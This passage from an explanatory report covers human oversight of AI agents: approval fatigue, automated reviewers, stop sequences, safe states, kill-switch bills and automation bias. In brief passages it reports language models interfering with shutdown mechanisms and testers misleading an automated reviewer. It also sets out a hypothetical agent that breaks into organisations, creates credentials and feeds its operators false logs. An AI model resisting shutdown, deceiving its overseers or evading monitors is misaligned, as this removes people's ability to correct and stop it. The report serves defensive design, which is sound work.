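The number of alerts probably matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten, although the study could not show that the alerts were the cause. Proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity, suppressing those of little value and requiring a reason for overriding a severe one. Each has proved feasible only at single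 sites. Giving a reason may become another habit, since O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common reasons, such as "Will monitor", revealed little.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies that link decision support to as much as 81 per cent fewer medication errors among inpatients, so hospitals should not assume they can switch the alerts off.

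Users of coding agents also approve most requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

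An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, one permission request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

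Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so real users may be more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 40 per cent, the rate assumed above for tired reviewers.

Many users avoid approval requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what is in the script.

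*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not treat it as proof that users trust the agent. The study suggests showing users whether they can undo an action. For example, a payment request could state whether the bank can still recall the money.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans and 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some users probably just wanted a different design, but they must have read the plan to know that.

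### What the developers changed

Anthropic and OpenAI responded by having a second AI model handle most approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without review, but a separate model checks most other actions before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must turn to a person, and if it is running unattended, the process ends. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

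*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within an isolated environment and need no review. A reviewing model checks the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stops and prompts the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

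In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse for people who check every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands.

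An automated reviewer doesn't tire, but it can make the same mistake every time. If it relies on the same kind of model as the agent, it may also share the agent's misunderstandings. A payment agent with an automated reviewer therefore still needs the bank's cap.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for directing human attention by risk comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display the marks only at the end of their own reading.

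*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection rates and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the previous one.

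| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so.

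The radiologists were told to recall women whose scans the AI ranked in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women. They were specialists looking at the original image, while a user of a coding agent often sees only a line of code.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from directing the second readings, because the AI's scores and marks also helped the radiologists find cancers. It also does not support leaving nine-tenths of the cases unchecked, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that in Germany, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI if nobody had read the 56.7 per cent of scans that the AI tagged as normal, but no one has tested this in practice.

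The Swedish results come from one region, one AI product and one make of scanner. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

### When speed matters

Friction can cost lives or money. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest cannot wait for a second signature, and a trade that is an hour late may lose more than the error it was meant to avoid. A delay is worth adding only if:

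**chance of error × loss per error × chance of catching it > cost of review and delay**

Suppose each action in the earlier example is a £500 payment and a clerk costs £30 an hour, so a two-minute check costs £1. Each check on the riskiest tenth of payments saves an average of 0.075 × £500 × 0.8 = £30. A check on any other payment saves an average of about £1.11, so a delay that costs 12 pence makes the check cost more than it saves. The calculation is less useful for rare errors that could ruin the company, because an average doesn't show how large a single loss could be.

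Human approval is the wrong protection when harm comes faster than a person can respond. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, could not work if it had to wait for a pilot's consent. Trading halts, covered in the section on finance, slow down a whole market without requiring anyone to approve each trade.

Designers can provide an emergency route for urgent cases that a person can still handle. A hospital might let a doctor proceed without the second signature and review the case the next day. If doctors use that route for a third of all orders, the hospital should probably change the rule.

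Designers must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. A payment can usually wait, but if nobody answers a request to change an infusion dose, the pump continues at the old dose, which may be more dangerous than making the change.

### No friction in front of the stop

One person must always be able to stop the agent immediately, without asking anyone. If a clerk needs a second signature and takes five minutes to find a manager, a company losing £20,000 a minute may lose another £100,000. The company can require two people to restart the agent, because delay usually costs much less once it has stopped.

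A stop command also should not wait in the same queue as approval requests or count towards the agent's rate limit. Cancelling held payments must be quick too. If the bank accepts only ten cancellations a minute, cancelling 640 payments one by one takes 64 minutes, so some payments held for one hour will go out before they can be cancelled. The company needs a single command that cancels them all.

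## Designing the stop and the safe state

An instant stop can still cause harm if it leaves the system in an unsafe state. Designers therefore need to choose the safe state before they build the stop, because the safe state determines what the stop must do and what has to keep running afterwards.

### What state is safe to stop in

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can fall back to a harmless idle state. Stopping a coding agent in the middle of a task, for example, usually only delays the work. A *fail-operational* system has to keep doing its job despite a fault. An aircraft's flight controls and a patient's ventilator are examples, since switching either off could kill someone.

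Many systems lie in between, because their stopped state is safe only for a while. A hovering drone is safe until its battery runs low. A person with type 1 diabetes can usually do without an insulin pump for a short time, but may become seriously ill within hours. The designer of such a system has to make a second comparison, in addition to the test of whether people can stop it before it does harm:

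**time the stopped state stays safe > time until someone or something takes over**

Suppose the company stops its payment agent at 18:00 on Thursday, and wages must leave the bank by noon on Friday. The stopped state is safe for 18 hours. If the clerks arrive at 9:00 on Friday and need six hours to prepare the wage run by hand, they will finish three hours late. The company needs either the short fallback program that pays wages automatically or a clerk who will work on Thursday evening.

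### Two robotaxis that stopped badly

The car industry calls a safe state the *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that the automation brings the car to when the trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling over to the kerb is often the best way to reach it.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact.

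The car chose its safe state based on its own assessment of the crash, and that assessment was wrong. Clearing the road makes sense after a minor scrape, but a car that has just hit something it cannot identify should probably stay where it is, even if it blocks a lane. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a crash.

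In the other case, cars caused trouble by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers, some of them in junctions, added to the congestion until Waymo suspended the service.

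A queue like this can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 90, then after 20 minutes 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes ten minutes to reach the front. While a single car waiting for advice is a nuisance, a whole fleet waiting can obstruct fire engines. Designers should therefore consider what happens when every unit enters the safe state at once, rather than only one car, because a power cut or a bad software update can cause that. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations.

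### Three ways to stop

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. Each has a fairly close equivalent in software.

| Category | Machine | Payment agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the motors at once | The gateway refuses everything and the bank revokes the agent's credentials immediately | Work is left half done |
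| 1 | Brake under power, then cut the power | The gateway refuses new payments, settles those under way, and then the bank revokes the credentials | Some payments under way may be wrong too |
| 2 | Brake under power and leave the power on | The gateway pauses the agent, which keeps its credentials and memory | A mistake or a fault can set the agent going again |

A Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, is not always the quickest or safest option. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning after the power is cut, whereas its motor could brake it in a few seconds. A robot arm without brakes may drop what it is holding. In software, stopping abruptly halfway through a database change can leave contradictory records, unless the database automatically undoes incomplete changes.

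Machine-safety rules allow an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, but not 2. A pause button on an agent's dashboard is a category 2 stop, so it is a useful control but a poor emergency stop. For most office agents, a sensible design is category 1 with a deadline. If the gateway has not settled a payment within, say, ten seconds, it cuts the agent off and leaves that payment for a clerk. When the company suspects fraud, it should use category 0, because preventing further losses during those ten seconds matters more than settling the payment cleanly.

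### Stopping a software agent, in order

The stop should begin by blocking new actions at the gateway. If the clerk clears the queue first, the agent keeps filling it. Clearing 200 queued payments might take five minutes, and an agent that makes 40 payments a minute would add another 200 in that time.

*Revoking credentials* comes next, in case the agent has a route around the gateway. Disabling an account is not always enough, because some access tokens remain valid until they expire. With a token that lasts an hour, the agent could still make 2,400 payments, worth £1.2 million at £500 each. The company should use tokens that last only a minute or two, or have the bank check each one against a list of revoked tokens. The program that carries out the stop needs its own credentials, because revoking shared ones would lock it out before it had cancelled anything. Its account should be able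 to cancel payments but not make them.

The program can then *cancel queued work*, including payments scheduled for later in the week. The section on finance describes a similar command that trading firms need for their open orders. Queues are easy to overlook because they are often held in other systems. The bank has its batch of accepted payments, the email server may hold messages to suppliers, and the operating system may have a job that restarts the agent every night at 2 a.m.

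A stop can also leave *half-finished transactions*. If an agent were stopped after sending a payment to the bank but before marking the invoice as paid, it would find an unpaid invoice when it restarted and pay it again. Giving each payment a unique reference solves most of this problem, since the bank can refuse a reference it has already received. For the remaining cases, the designer has to decide in advance whether to complete the transaction, reverse it or freeze it until a person has reviewed it. Freezing is the safest default for money, provided someone deals with the frozen items before they fall due.

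The stop must also reach *copies and sub-agents*. An agent may have started helpers to read invoices or follow up with suppliers, and ending the main program may leave them running. The list of running programs must come from the platform that starts them, because the agent's own list may be incomplete. Designers can make this easier by issuing each helper a credential that depends on the agent's, so that revoking the agent's credential also revokes those of its helpers.

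Confirmation that an agent has stopped should come from a system it cannot write to. A dashboard may show "stopped" merely because the command was sent. A bank record showing no new payments from any company account is much better evidence. Staff should watch that record at least until the longest-lived access token would have expired.

Stopping an agent can destroy the logs people need to learn what went wrong. For example, shutting down a rented virtual machine may erase the agent's working memory and temporary files. The company should copy these after the block is in place, so that copying does not delay the stop, and before it deletes anything.

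The last item is the *conditions for restart*, which the company should write down in advance. On a machine, resetting the emergency stop only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophic cases, separates containing an AI system from removing the threat, and warns that lifting containment too early restores the situation that existed before it. Likewise, if the accounts clerks turn the agent back on while the PDF reader still shifts a column, they will soon have to stop it again. Reasonable conditions would be that staff have found and fixed the cause, matched every frozen payment against the bank's record, and rerun the tests. The agent could then restart at five payments a minute instead of 40.

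Doing these steps by hand would take far longer than the 2.5 minutes in which the agent can lose £50,000, so a program should run at least the first three from a single command. The section on combining the layers covers how to rehearse the whole sequence.

### A stop that works without the agent's help

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is a request, and the agent may not act on it. It may not read new messages until it finishes a long task, or it may lose the instruction when its memory fills up, as the email-deleting agents did. In some tests, language models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down. Every step in the sequence therefore has to work even if the agent ignores it. Like the gateway, the program that runs the stop must be out of the agent's reach.

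With a *keep-alive signal*, people or a trusted program keep sending permission to continue, and the system halts when permission does not arrive. This works even if someone cuts the line that would have carried a stop command. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg suggests building this into data-centre chips, which would need a message every minute. For the payment agent, the gateway could require a signal every 30 seconds, so that at most 20 payments go out after the signal ends.

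However, a network fault will also stop a healthy system. That is acceptable for a system that pays invoices but not for a ventilator, which should switch to a fallback and sound an alarm if it loses the signal. In Nitzberg's version, a fault in whatever sends the signal could also halt every chip that depends on it.

### Who can stop what

The company controls its own gateway, but if the agent has got past it, someone else may control the next place where it can be stopped. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels at which a stop can act, from the hardware up to the software and communications that let an agent act online. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have the technical control to carry out a stop and may be neither the developer nor the owner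 of the AI.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges a similar set of measures in a series of steps that starts with monitoring. The table follows the later steps and adds what else each stop is likely to interrupt.

| Measure | Who can take it | What else it may interrupt | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials or disconnect the agent voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Programs that share the credentials or connection | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
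| Shut down the model | Developer | Every other customer of that model | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | Every other tenant | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, the operator of the shared site | Other traffic on the same routes | One missed route keeps the agent online |
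| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Other users of the same supply | Backup generators keep the facility running |

The damage tends to grow further down the table, but Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A narrow stop may be enough when a criminal is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its environment without the operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and more coordination.

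A broad stop can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. If a vendor shuts down a model because one customer's agent is overpaying invoices, it also stops agents that other customers may be using to schedule nurses or answer emergency calls. Those customers' only protection is a fallback that does not depend on the same model. Preparing fallbacks also makes people readier to order a stop. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know society can cope with it.

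According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a stop needs to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who is responsible for that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Most of this can be known in advance. The company could keep a page listing the emergency numbers of its bank, cloud provider and model vendor, and the exact request each will accept from a clerk at night. Without that page, finding the right person may take up more of the intervention time than everything else combined.

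Cutting the power is among the least dependable ways to stop an AI system. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully and swiftly cut its electricity. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. The sites are also hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done in smaller, less visible places.

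They illustrate the problem with an imagined case. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm sees nothing wrong. Even here, they assume that the agent cannot move elsewhere faster than people can find it, and they acknowledge that shutting it down is unlikely to work if it can.

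### The dispute over stops ordered by governments

In 2026, US legislators proposed letting the government order a stop when a company does not act. The most detailed bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

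One of the bill's two parts would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the work is close to a recovery function. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

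Under the other part, the department could order a company to act once the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the trigger as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's definition is broader and covers a system that pursues any unintended goal outside testing, including one that alters its safety restrictions without authorisation. It might therefore apply to a coding agent that edits its own permissions file. An incident can also qualify if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, or if unintended conduct kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

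A company under an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this through an audit, inspection or similar review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during that process. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system. At the maximum fine, the smallest would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days, but a company that earns $50 billion might be able to absorb it.

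The bill might not have applied to the break-in that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents within structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, and that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill would probably not cover the firm in the Brown scenario either, because a mid-sized company is unlikely to meet the revenue threshold. The developer might meet the threshold but does not control the agent.

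As of late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which supporters would have to reintroduce it. CSET's analysis links to two other kill-switch proposals, one in the Senate and one from Representative Kean. A broader bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes an emergency authority, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing certain duties of their own on AI developers, but one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

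Many of the largest AI companies are based in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). It did not require a shutoff, but CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that Newsom used it to ask experts to consider one. Their recommendations came out on 18 November. They include verified protocols for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

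The panel's proposed shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

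By contrast, the UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US", which points to the main objection for a smaller country, that a British switch would not stop systems that run abroad.

Supporters of a state power to shut down AI systems have a good argument about incentives. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that cutting off a system locally is "probably technically trivial", but that companies have little reason to do it because they would lose money and an advantage over competitors. A company may wait for more certainty than the public would want before stopping its best-selling model.

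Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who may order a stop, what it would shut off and when it is justified. Lieu's bill specifies who may order a stop, and its definitions partly address when one is justified, but they are broad enough to leave an official a great deal of discretion. Colgan and colleagues object instead that the debate focuses on who should decide and neglects whether anyone could carry out the decision.

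Requiring companies to maintain a working stop is easier to defend than giving officials the power to order its use. A company needs a working stop anyway, and a regulator can test it before an emergency. The power to order a stop would add protection only in incidents slow enough for officials to learn of them, consult and act. Under Lieu's bill, a company has up to 15 days to report an incident, and the department must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before it issues an order. An order could help against an agent that spreads over several weeks, but it would come too late for a company whose agent loses £20,000 a minute or for the owner of a database that an agent deletes in nine seconds.

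## Preparing people to take over

When the payment agent stops on a Thursday evening, clerks have to prepare Friday's wages themselves. The six-hour estimate for this work holds only if they still know how to do it. If the agent has done every wage run for two years, the clerk who knew the procedure may have left, and the others may have seen it only on a dashboard.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to create such gaps. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about process plants, argued that automation makes both watching and taking over harder.

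Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can detect problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Companies also often automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task" because the person cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

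Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An expert who has only monitored a system for a long time may have become an inexperienced operator, and has to take over when something is wrong and the work needs more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors never did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

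Bainbridge based her paper's argument on earlier studies and did not test it. Later experiments in medicine clearly support her concern about checking a machine's decisions, but their support for her concern about skill is mixed.

### From noticing to acting

A person who takes over has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. These steps make up most of the intervention time, and designers can shorten each one.

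Alerts help people notice when they need to take over. Much of the evidence comes from cars that steer and brake themselves but sometimes need the driver to take over. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to 64.7 per cent shorter takeover times. It also links head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, to 14.8 per cent shorter times. For a driver who would otherwise need four seconds, a head-up display would save about 0.6 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 18 metres.

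An alert should also include its reason. A clerk who reads "agent error" has to search for the problem, whereas "nine payments in ten minutes exceed their purchase orders" shows where to look. Bainbridge added that automatic systems should fail obviously, because they can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller that opens a valve further to offset a growing leak keeps the tank level steady until the valve is fully open. An alarm on the valve's position would reveal the leak sooner than one on the tank level.

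Understanding depends on *situation awareness*, or knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, so the display should show who or what is in control, what has happened recently and what is due next. If it doesn't show who or what is in control, a clerk may pay wages by hand that the fallback program is also paying.

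What people do while they wait also affects how quickly they can take over. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another pooled analysis, found that drivers took longer to take over if they first had to free their hands or their activity had blocked their view of the road. A clerk on standby can do other paperwork at the same desk, but should not be in a meeting on another floor.

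People need enough warning to decide well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, describes the trade-off for drivers: too little warning makes the takeover less safe and comfortable, and too much reduces alertness. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that results vary strongly across 129 studies, so a single average is a poor guide. If drivers needed four seconds on average but one in 20 needed at least ten, a six-second warning would exceed the average but still be too short for at least one driver in 20.

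People may also hesitate if they could lose their job or be sued over a decision. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for disregarding advice that was correct. A company cannot change the law, but it can promise not to penalise anyone who, in good faith, stops an agent that was working properly. Some staff may then intervene too often. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Reviewing every stop, without blame, would help the company find out whether the agent or the training needs attention.

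The person should be able to take over with a single control that always does the same thing and can't be mistaken for another. The display should then confirm who is in control, because pilots and automation have sometimes worked against each other, as the section on aviation describes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that reaction time reveals too little about the quality of a takeover, and examines how long drivers need to stabilise the car. Similarly, a clerk may stop the agent in one second but need an hour to pay the first supplier correctly.

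Some failures develop within seconds, leaving no time for a person to take over. For these, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### How many systems one person can watch

Suppose each agent needs a supervisor's help once every two hours, and each request takes four minutes on average. A supervisor of ten agents is busy a third of the time. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

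**wait ≈ busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average handling time**

| Agents per supervisor | Share of time busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 20 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 makes the wait four times as long. A supervisor's spare time keeps waits short, though a manager who sees a supervisor idle for a third of the day may want to add more agents. If a faulty agent can do unacceptable harm in 2.5 minutes, even ten agents are too many, because some waits will be much longer than the average. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but many robotaxis requested help at once during the San Francisco power cut. A company therefore needs extra staff on call or a safe state in which its agents can wait.

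### When the AI is wrong

People can accept a wrong answer even when they have plenty of time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

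The physicians with error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with some wrong ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI, although doing so was voluntary.

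The comparison group had correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI. Sánchez adds that there was no untrained group, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Still, 20 hours of training was not enough to prevent the problem, which is a poor sign for providers who hope to meet the EU AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias with a short training module.

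Other experiments point the same way. Sánchez describes the two on mammograms, and *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports the one on autism.

| Task | Result with correct AI advice or no AI | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rate mammograms | 79.7% correct, with correct advice | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists rate mammograms | 82.3% correct, with correct advice | 45.5% |
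| Screening readers look for cancers that the AI missed | 71% found, without AI | 39% |
| Clinicians diagnose autism in children | 62.5% correct, with correct advice | 40.0% |

The third row is the most informative because it compares wrong AI output with no AI at all. It also shows that people can be misled when an AI fails to flag something. A clerk who looks only at the payments a monitor has marked may make the same mistake. The study had only ten readers and 60 examinations, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

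The radiologists in the first two rows read 40 test mammograms with an AI that the researchers had simulated, and it was wrong on 12 of them. Real systems are wrong far less often, so these experiments show that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens at work. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

In the autism study, clinicians' confidence did not match the AI's accuracy, so a company should not treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence. People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

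### Does the skill fade?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, and measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced doctors found one in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

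The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill, measured by how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal.

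| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

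Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but less so about takeovers, because a person who takes over from a failed system has usually been relying on it until that moment, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study.

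A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could mask an effect of the AI. Loss of skill is plausible and worth measuring, but the evidence does not establish how common or lasting it is.

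### A trial that improved oversight

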